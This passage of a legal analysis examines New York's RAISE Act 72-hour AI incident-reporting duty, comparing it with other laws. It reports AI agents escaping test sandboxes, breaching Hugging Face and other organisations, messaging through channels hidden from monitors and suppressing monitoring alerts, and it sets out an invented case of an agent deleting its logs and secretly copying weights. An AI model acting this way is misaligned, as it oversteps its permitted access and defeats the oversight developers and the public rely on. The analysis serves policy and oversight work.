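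The state can also learn of near misses from quarterly summaries. Every three months, large frontier developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. National Law Review reports that current DFS guidance sets the deadline at thirty days after the quarter ends, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. If the developer's assessment discussed an escape that hurt nobody, the summary might include it, up to four months after it happened.

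### How the deadline compares with others

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer fifteen days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A California State Assembly committee analysis wrongly counts the fifteen days from the incident itself, which would be much stricter. In the hospital example, if the developer discovered the incident on 2 March, the California report would be due on 17 March.

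Illinois's own law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It uses only the reasonable-belief trigger, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so developers there can't argue about the word "or". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the required contents of a report as the date, the reasons and a plain description. A developer could probably draft one report for both states.

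The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its reporting deadlines vary with the kind of harm.

| Rule | Trigger | Time | Recipient | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 899-aa | Discovery of the breach | 30 days | Affected New Yorkers; state agencies must hear too, with no fixed number of days | Any breach of private information, even one person's |
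| DFS cybersecurity rule | Determining that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | DFS | Incidents that another government body must hear about, that could materially harm operations, or that put ransomware into a material part of a firm's systems |
| RAISE Act | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | DIGIT | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm |
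| SB 53 (California) | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition of catastrophic risk as New York's |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency | Critical safety incidents, under a law that largely tracks New York's and California's |
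| EU code of practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure (2 days), serious cybersecurity breaches (5), deaths (10), other serious harm (15) |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's. The comparison with Illinois comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

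A law with a longer deadline can cover incidents that a law with a shorter one leaves out. The EU code's five-day rule covers the theft of a model's weights even when nobody gets hurt, but New York's 72-hour rule doesn't cover such a theft. Section 899-aa has the longest deadline in the table, but one stolen Social Security number can start it.

One incident can also trigger several deadlines, because duties under the RAISE Act add to those under other laws, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows. If a model escapes its developer's control, injures someone and downloads New Yorkers' medical records, the developer could have 72 hours to tell DIGIT, fifteen days to tell California and thirty days to write to the patients, or to tell the hospital if the records belong to it.

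### What the final definition dropped

The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered many more events. It also had a 72-hour deadline, but the reports of "safety incidents" were to go to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A safety incident was either a known case of critical harm or one of these events, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm:

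- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

The National Law Review gives most of that list, and Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* explains the increased-risk condition. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

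Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amending bill, S. 8828, repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

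The final text cuts reporting of near misses the most. Under the 2025 text, a developer whose model weights were stolen by a criminal group would very likely have had to report the theft within 72 hours. Under the final text, it must report only after someone is killed or injured, or after the damage exceeds $1 billion. The same applies when a model acts on its own or gets past a control, unless it also deceives its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

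The final version is broader in two respects. It lowers the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, and it extends the reporting duty to every frontier developer, whereas the 2025 bill covered only those that had spent heavily on computing. But catastrophes with 51 to 99 casualties are presumably much rarer than stolen weights or failed controls, so the narrowing matters far more.

Hochul had a fair point about specificity. "A model acting on its own" describes what customers now pay for AI agents to do, and the condition about increased risk was vague. The legislature could have met her objection by defining those events more tightly. Instead, it required harm, and so gave up most of the early warning that a 72-hour deadline is supposed to provide.

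### Is 72 hours better than fifteen days?

In the bill's findings, the legislature says that prompt reporting keeps public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and lets the government monitor dangerous new capabilities as they appear. Speed matters more for AI models than for most products because thousands of customers may be running the same model, so a fault that injures a patient in Albany on Tuesday could injure one in Buffalo on Wednesday. Fifteen days is five times as long as 72 hours, and a developer can run a faulty model that whole time without breaking the reporting rule.

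The short deadline also puts little burden on developers, at least for a clear incident, because the report is brief and they can amend it later.

The case for a fifteen-day deadline depends on incidents whose cause is unclear. Working out whether a model "materially contributed" to a disaster may take more than 72 hours, especially when the customer holds the logs. A developer with a 72-hour deadline will sometimes report an event that turns out to be an ordinary software fault, and the people writing the report may also be the ones trying to fix the model. DIGIT would then have to sort the serious reports from the cautious ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned DFS of a similar problem with cyber incident reports in 2023.

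Supporters of the longer period can also point to the 24-hour rule. If lives are in immediate danger, the developer must already have told someone who can act. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator and can't send emergency help, so supporters can fairly ask what it would do on day three that it couldn't do on day fifteen. It can pass a report to other government bodies, and it could spot the same fault at two developers. How useful that would be depends on its staff, which is only now forming. In September 2026 Hochul named Marc Gilman as the office's deputy director for the RAISE Act and its first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

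On balance, 72 hours seems right for an Act this narrow. A loose definition would create a serious risk of flooding DIGIT with trivial reports, but New York's final definition covers so little that DIGIT may wait a long time for its first valid one. California should provide some evidence soon. Its first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the number of incidents is tiny, the objection about trivial reports will be much weaker.

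The choice may not matter much to the largest developers. A company that operates in New York, California and Illinois will have to meet the 72-hour deadline for most incidents anyway, so it has little reason to delay the California report for another twelve days.

### Has anything changed the duty?

DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register there by 1 January. Judging by Infobae's account, DIGIT's page restates the Act's two triggers for the 72-hour deadline but doesn't seem to explain what makes a belief reasonable or whose knowledge counts. The Act lets the office settle such questions by regulation, but it doesn't appear to have proposed one. Until it does, developers can rely only on the Act's wording and the state's record with other deadlines.

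A federal rule could eventually replace the New York report. DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard, as long as it sends DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. Missing the federal deadline would still violate New York's Act. DIGIT must make any designation by regulation, and it apparently has not made one. A federal rule with a fifteen-day deadline would probably not qualify.

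The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted, or displaced by federal law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado rewrote that law before any court ruled. Nobody appears to have sued over the RAISE Act.

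Congress is the more serious threat to the deadline. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Trahan's November summary of the bill instead calls for "floor preemption", which would let state laws remain in force if they are more protective than the federal one.

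New York's reporting rule might not pass that test. If Congress required reports of stolen weights within fifteen days, New York's law would require faster reports but cover fewer events, and a court would have to decide which law protects people more. For now, the bill is not law. On 27 November, Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the date the RAISE Act takes effect.

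## Would the AI incidents of 2026 have been reportable, and by what date?

The AI incidents of 2026 probably wouldn't have been reportable, based on the facts now public. AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, but no death or injury appears in any account of these events. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm. The fourth, deception of the developer, might fit some of these events, depending on details that the companies haven't published.

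The due dates below would have applied if the RAISE Act had been in force and the event had qualified. Here, a public statement or a message to the victim counts as a report to DIGIT. This favors the companies, because the Act requires an actual filing.

| Incident | Earliest start and due date | Latest start and due date | Actual disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | About 27 June; due 30 June | 5 August; due 8 August | 21 July, to the public | From 21 days late to 18 days early |
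| An OpenAI agent opens files on an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | 1 August; due 4 August | 31 August; due 3 September | 10 September, to the Australian government | From 37 days late to 7 days late |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | April; due by 3 May | 30 July; due 2 August | 30 July, to the public | From at least 88 days late to 3 days early |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies, May | May; due by 3 June | The day Google confirmed it in September; due three days later | September, to the public | From at least 90 days late to 3 days early |

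### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and announced this on 21 July.

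OpenAI lost control of the agents, but loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The damage was also far below $1 billion. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53, the model for New York's law, expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower than that. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so the exclusion probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI unless the test plan also aimed to provoke deception.

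It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all. In its August account, OpenAI says that they "communicated through unauthorized channels", and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a secret messaging board. Using a board that nobody at OpenAI was watching wouldn't by itself be deception, but the deception category fits much better if the agents chose the board, or disguised their messages, so that OpenAI's monitors wouldn't notice. The agents' logged reasoning might show whether they did.

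The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would find that hard to deny after calling the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI also concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

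OpenAI says that an internal-only research model was the main driver of the attack, which would have given it another defence, because the Act requires a link to New York. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it. The internal model might therefore fall outside the Act, unless OpenAI developed or ran part of it in New York. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and a released model with users in New York is much easier to bring within the law.

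If the event qualified, the 72 hours would most naturally start on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. A report would then have been due on 23 July. OpenAI publicly disclosed the event on 21 July.

The Attorney General could argue for an earlier deadline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Deception can be reportable even without a victim, so one of those earlier episodes might have been a reportable incident. Suppose an engineer saw and understood such a sign on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. The report would have been due on 30 June, three weeks before OpenAI said anything. The argument is weak for a sign that nobody noticed, because the Act requires the developer to have learned the facts.

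The deadline could arguably also be counted from 16 July. If somebody at OpenAI already knew that its agents had been loose on the internet that weekend, Hugging Face's description of an autonomous attacker should have been enough to establish a reasonable belief. The deadline would then have been 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI could argue that the deadline should run from a later date, because on 20 July it may have known that its agents were responsible without knowing that they had concealed anything. But it described the messaging board at a security conference on 5 August, and could hardly claim not to have known about it by then. So 5 August is the latest start date it could reasonably defend. The deadline could not run from the full technical report of 26 August, because the reasonable-belief test does not let a company wait until its investigation ends.

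### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on 18 June on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Opening a file doesn't injure anybody, so the harm-based categories would apply only if doing so led to harm, for example if the agent had altered a patient's record and a doctor then gave the wrong drug. There is no public evidence that anything like this happened.

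The deception category applies only if the agent hid its activity from OpenAI. The company didn't know about the activity for at least six weeks, which could suggest concealment, but poor monitoring would explain the delay just as well. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

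This is the only one of the four cases in which the disclosure would have been late whichever defensible start date is used. If OpenAI learned of the access on 31 August, a report was due on 3 September and the message to Canberra was a week late. If it learned on 1 August, the message was 37 days late. The initial report doesn't have to identify which files the agent opened, though OpenAI could say it needed the time to establish that.

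Whether OpenAI's message would have been on time also depends on the length of the deadline. Under California's fifteen-day deadline, it would have been on time if the company had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

### Anthropic and Google

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies during a test in May.

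Neither disclosure indicates the kind of harm the Act requires. To apply the deception category, DIGIT would need to know what each test was for and whether the model concealed anything from its developer. A model that mistook a real company's server for part of the exercise and recorded everything it did there would not have deceived anyone. If the model had edited that record, the category would be more likely to apply.

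The reporting period could have started on dates months apart, depending on when each company understood what had happened. If an Anthropic employee read the results of an April test in April and saw that the target was a real organisation, the report was due by 3 May at the latest. If Anthropic found out only by going back through old tests in late July, it disclosed the breaches promptly. The Hugging Face attack may have prompted such a review, but that is a guess based on Anthropic's announcement coming nine days after OpenAI's. Each of the three breaches could also have had its own deadline, since Anthropic may have learned of them on different days.

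Google's position looks a little weaker. A company that "confirms" something has usually known about it for at least a short while, so counting from the day of the confirmation favors Google. In July, about two months after Gemini's test, KQED listed Google DeepMind among the developers that hadn't revealed a containment failure, and warned that their silence didn't mean they had none.

### Did agents disable OpenAI's monitoring?

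In early October OpenAI reported discovering that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This disclosure is less famous than the other four but may come closer to the definition than any of them.

Agents in internal deployment are doing real work, so the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't normally apply. An agent that suppresses an alert to hide what it is doing has used deception to subvert its developer's monitoring, which is almost word for word what the Act describes. The Act would apply only if the agents actually did this, because it covers a model that "uses" deceptive techniques, not one that merely could. They must also have done it covertly, because an agent that openly switches off a monitoring program while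 fixing a server hasn't deceived anyone.

If both conditions were met and the conduct showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the 72 hours would have started when OpenAI discovered the conduct. Depending on that date, the October publication could have been on time or weeks late.

### Was New Yorkers' private information taken?

There is no public evidence that any of these incidents involved New York residents' data, though one resident's data would be enough for section 899-aa to apply.

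Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It was still checking whether customer or partner data was affected. If it discovered the breach on 13 July and private information was involved, its letters to New Yorkers would have been due by 12 August.

The five customer datasets are unlikely to have contained Social Security numbers or medical records, because their names and files suggested links to hacking benchmarks. A credential that lets one program log in to another isn't private information either, unless it also opens a person's account. The law could still have been triggered if the internal datasets included employee records.

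The Medicare files could easily have held health information, but about Australians. A New York resident who was once covered by the scheme might appear in them, though nobody has reported this. For the six organisations that Anthropic's and Google's models entered, the answer depends on what the models opened.

Even if an agent did take New Yorkers' data, the duty to notify them would fall on the business that owned or licensed the data. Section 899-aa doesn't clearly require the agent's developer to tell that business anything, so the business may not discover the breach until the developer contacts it. If a model copied customer records in April and the developer told the business on 30 July, the business could send its letters as late as 29 August, about four months after the theft, and still meet the thirty-day limit.

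### Did the companies report to California?

California said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York modelled its definition on California's, so California's position is the best available evidence of how DIGIT might have treated the attack. But it doesn't bind New York, and California took it before OpenAI's October disclosure about monitoring.

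Pho adds in Mission Local that SB 53 didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. This is Pho's conclusion, not a statement by the state. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the German incident before Reuters reported it in September.

No company is publicly known to have filed an SB 53 report about any of these events. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that could mean it contacted the FBI rather than filing an SB 53 report. A company could also have filed a report voluntarily without the public finding out. The state has a confidential channel for these reports, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to the text in Counsel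 Stack. The reports go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

The public won't be able to obtain incident reports through New York's public records law either, because the Act exempts them. DIGIT's first annual summary, with anonymised figures, isn't due until 2028.

### What have state attorneys general done?

Attorneys general acted without waiting for anyone to decide whether the attack was reportable. Fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who report misconduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that they were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the signatories, and New York isn't among them. (The announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental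 model in July. By OpenAI's account the main model was for internal use only.)

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint's two claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that its testing is a public nuisance. As reported, neither claim is for failing to file an incident report on time.

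The suit alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and cooperated with the state, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. No court has tested the allegations. The figure of 80 refers to losses of control, many of which may not have led to a break-in.

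New York's Attorney General isn't publicly known to have brought a case over an AI agent's intrusion. On 17 November, the day after California sued, the office announced an AI enforcement unit called ASSET, which will enforce the RAISE Act and the breach law. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that a few states have filed or are considering actions over such intrusions, generally under consumer protection law. New York has similar statutes, sections 349 and 63(12), so an event outside the RAISE Act's definition could still lead to a lawsuit if the company had misled people about it.

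### Is the definition too narrow?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, called the Hugging Face attack "the first very big example" of an AI system escaping in a way that harmed a third party. A law written for dangerous AI seems poorly designed if it doesn't require a report of such an event. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was saying the governor should have signed SB 1047, his earlier, stricter bill.

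The narrowness was deliberate. SB 53's sponsors changed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes a law weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. New York then dropped its own broader June 2025 text, which would very likely have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July.

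Still, there are reasonable arguments for exempting such events from reporting. The RAISE Act is about catastrophes, and the agents opened five datasets on Hugging Face with no reported damage to the site's other public content. Developers run hacking tests to learn what their models can do, and a duty to report every mishap could lead some to test less. OpenAI also announced its role within a day of identifying its agents, though no deadline required it to, and later let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened.

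The worry about too many reports is overstated. If all of the 80-odd losses of control that California alleges had happened in 2026 and OpenAI had reported every one, DIGIT would have received fewer than two reports a week from the company. Several developers reporting at that rate would strain a new office, but a regulator can plan for that workload.

Voluntary disclosure has a worse record than the Hugging Face case suggests. The public learned of the German incident from journalists about four months after it happened, and Australia didn't learn of the June incident until September. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so a regulator that relies on their announcements can't tell whether a developer that announces few incidents is careful or is withholding them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) similarly argues that California will need to ensure that enough information on serious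 incidents reaches the government. Such incidents are also likely to become more frequent as models improve.

A wider definition would have made the most difference in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew for at least ten days that its agent had opened a government's files before it told that government. Hugging Face spent several days not knowing who had attacked it, and a duty to report wouldn't have shortened that time if OpenAI didn't know either.

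On balance the definition is too narrow, but the legislature could fix it without restoring the whole 2025 list. It could add one category for incidents in which a frontier model gets into an outside organisation's systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would cover all four cases here and exclude the escapes that never reached anyone else's computers. It would also be easy to apply, since a developer can usually tell whether a server belongs to somebody else.

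OpenAI has asked California for something similar. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. The passage Engadget quotes covers monitoring and doesn't mention a duty to report, but better monitoring would still start the 72-hour reporting period sooner.

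Congress may widen the definition of a reportable incident first. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, the pending federal bill, has a 72-hour deadline and four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require no harm. If it passes in that form, federal law could require a developer to report an incident that New York's law doesn't cover.

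## How would the Attorney General discover and prove a late AI report?

The Attorney General would probably learn of a hidden AI incident from an employee, and would prove the case with the developer's own messages. Outsiders often notice a theft of personal data. A bank warned EZcontactsUSA that its customers' cards were being used for fraud, and PJ&A heard from the hackers themselves. Thieves profit from stolen data by using it, selling it or demanding a ransom, all of which involve someone outside the company. But if an AI agent deletes part of its own activity log inside a laboratory, nobody outside has any reason to complain.

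If an incident injures someone, people outside the developer will know about the injury but may not know that a frontier model was involved. A hospital whose medication software overdoses a patient will call the software's seller, which may have built the product on another company's model. Deception of the developer is the hardest kind of incident to detect because it can happen without injuring anyone.

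### What reaches the state without a tip

The easiest case is a developer that files late. DIGIT can compare the incident date with the filing date, and a gap of several weeks should lead it to ask when the developer found out about the incident.

Members of the public can also report incidents to DIGIT under section 1422(1) of the Act. DIGIT's form must ask them for the same four things it asks developers for, including why the event qualifies as a safety incident. A nurse could describe what happened to her patient but would struggle to say whether the developer had lost control of a frontier model. DIGIT must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from the public.

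Still, a report from the nurse could help establish the deadline. Each large frontier developer must give DIGIT three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving government inquiries. If DIGIT phones that person and describes the nurse's account, the developer learns those facts at a time that DIGIT's own records can prove.

DIGIT doesn't have to pass anything on to the Attorney General. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, it "shall consider" sending incident reports and risk summaries, "as appropriate", and may take trade secrets and national security into account. An official who notices that a report is four days late could settle the matter with a phone call instead of a referral. The Attorney General can sue without a referral, but may not learn that the report was late.

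A developer could accidentally reveal an unreported incident in its quarterly summary. If its first-quarter summary mentions that an agent disabled its monitoring in January, and DIGIT has no incident report from that month, the mismatch would be a reason to question the developer. But a developer that is hiding an incident can leave it out, because it writes the summary itself.

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Companies sometimes describe past misbehaviour in such documents, as OpenAI did in October when it disclosed that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Anyone with access to DIGIT's files could compare them with these disclosures. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the state's new AI testing centre at Binghamton University can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it will probably contribute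 less.

DFS discovered the unreported breach at Residential, a mortgage lender, through a routine examination. The RAISE Act doesn't provide for routine examinations of AI developers, so DIGIT will depend mostly on the information people send it.

### Tips from AI workers

On 17 September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James asked workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Workers can report anonymously through a secure portal on her office's website. James said that the promise of AI was "no excuse for using this technology to break the law", in a statement quoted by Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*. Her alert named no company or investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

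The alert doesn't limit tips to events that the RAISE Act covers. The office says it can also sue over weak data security, fraud and hacking, including under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A worker who reports an escape that hurt nobody may therefore give the Attorney General grounds to sue, even if the developer had no duty to report it to DIGIT.

An anonymous tip can help the Attorney General's office start a case, but it is less useful for winning one because the office can't call an unknown person as a witness. A good tip gives investigators a date, a project name and the channel where staff discussed the problem, so they can demand those particular records.

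The RAISE Act does not protect the worker, although an earlier version of the bill did, as Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law probably provides much of the missing protection. It forbids retaliation against an employee who tells a public body about conduct that she reasonably believes to be illegal, although she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first. An engineer in San Francisco would more naturally rely on California law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* puts California ahead of other states in protecting AI whistleblowers because of SB 53.

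Even so, some insiders are willing to speak. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified to the New York City Council in October, according to Boston 25 News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. The council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines AI companies pay for breaking the law. The RAISE Act offers no such reward, and a city law probably couldn't give them a share of a state penalty.

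### The ASSET Unit

The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will handle RAISE Act cases. It is part of the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel for the division, will lead the unit, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

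The unit also has to enforce laws on chatbots, data security, intimate images and AI-generated performers in advertisements, develop policy proposals, and give technical help to other investigations. Legal 500 reported that the office was still hiring attorneys for the unit in late November, and the office doesn't appear to have announced how large the unit will be. A late-report case needs somebody who can read an agent's activity log and tell tampering from a storage fault, so the choice of technical staff may matter as much as the number of lawyers.

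### What the Attorney General has to prove

The Attorney General would have to prove five things, each presumably to the usual civil standard of more likely true than not.

| What the office must prove | Likely evidence |
|---|---|
| The model is a frontier model that someone developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | Training records; accounts of customers in New York |
| The company was a large frontier developer | Its filing with DIGIT; revenue for the previous calendar year |
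| The event was a critical safety incident | Activity logs, medical or police records, risk assessments |
| The 72 hours had started | Alerts, messages, escalation records, meeting notes |
| No report arrived in time | DIGIT's records |

For a well-known company, the first two should be easy to prove. DIGIT will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and a company on it can hardly deny being one. If a developer disputes the size of its model, investigators can estimate the computing from the hardware. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and are busy 40% of the time, together average 8 × 10^18 operations a second. They would pass the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations after about 145 days.

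The third element is harder to prove than it looks. A developer's duty to report may start with a reasonable belief, but the duty is to report a critical safety incident. If the event turns out not to have been one, the developer can argue that it had no duty to report, however alarming the facts seemed at the time. The Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm. A developer could therefore win a case over an injured patient by proving months later that a faulty pump, not its model, caused the injury.

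To obtain a penalty under the RAISE Act, unlike under section 899-aa, the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the violation was knowing or reckless. The RAISE Act's penalty clause applies where a developer "fails to report an incident as required", and since the Act requires a report within 72 hours, a late one should count as a failure.

The company will hold most of the evidence. State attorneys general can subpoena documents and compel testimony before they file a lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*. The RAISE Act contains no subpoena clause, but section 63(12) of the Executive Law authorises the Attorney General to issue subpoenas. In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general used such powers to demand internal documents from OpenAI about user data, children's safety and advertising. The group included New York, according to two unnamed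 people quoted in The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*.

Unlike section 899-aa, the RAISE Act doesn't require a company to write down why it decided not to report, so that record may not exist. Investigators may have to reconstruct the decision from messages, if the company still has them.

### An invented case with six possible starting dates

Suppose a large frontier developer in Manhattan uses its own coding agent to maintain its software. An outside contractor keeps backup copies of the agent's activity logs and checks them for tampering. The developer reports to DIGIT at noon on Friday 28 May 2027, and a subpoena later produces these records.

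| Time (May 2027) | What the record shows | Report due if the 72 hours start here | How late the report was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 10, 02:14 | An automated alert flags a 41-minute gap in the agent's log | 13 May, 02:14 | 15 days 10 hours |
| Tue 11, 10:00 | The contractor's analyst notes in her own firm's files that the agent deleted the missing entries | 14 May, 10:00 | 14 days 2 hours |
| Wed 12, 15:20 | She has sent the backup. An engineer messages his manager that the agent copied model weights to an unapproved server and hid this from the monitors | 15 May, 15:20 | 12 days 21 hours |
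| Fri 14, 16:00 | Meeting notes: managers cut off the agent's access to the weights and agree to call the event "a logging anomaly" | 17 May, 16:00 | 10 days 20 hours |
| Thu 20, 14:00 | In new tests the agent evades the monitors seven times out of ten. The developer's framework treats five as a sign of catastrophic risk | 23 May, 14:00 | 4 days 22 hours |
| Thu 27, 10:00 | The incident committee determines that a critical safety incident occurred | 30 May, 10:00 | On time |

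The Attorney General would start with the engineer's message of 12 May. By then someone at the company knew that the agent had deceived its developer and got past the monitoring during ordinary work rather than a test. Secretly copying a model's weights is a plausible first step towards escaping control, so the message is arguably also evidence of the increase in catastrophic risk. The meeting two days later supports this reading, because managers don't usually cut off an agent's access over a logging anomaly.

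The company would answer that the engineer knew about deception but not about catastrophic risk, and the definition requires both. Many programs copy files to the wrong place, and until the tests on 20 May nobody knew whether the agent could reliably beat the monitors or had succeeded once by luck. The company would say that managers cut off access as a precaution, and that they should be able to do so without admitting that a catastrophe was more likely.

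A court might accept that argument, but the company would still lose. Its report was late if the 72 hours started before noon on 25 May, three days before it filed, and even the tests came five days before that cut-off. The Attorney General only has to prove that the company had enough facts by the 25th, not the exact minute when it formed a reasonable belief. DFS was in a similar position with Delta Dental, whose report was late under even the most favorable starting date. The exact minute would decide the case only if the company had filed much sooner, for example on 16 May.

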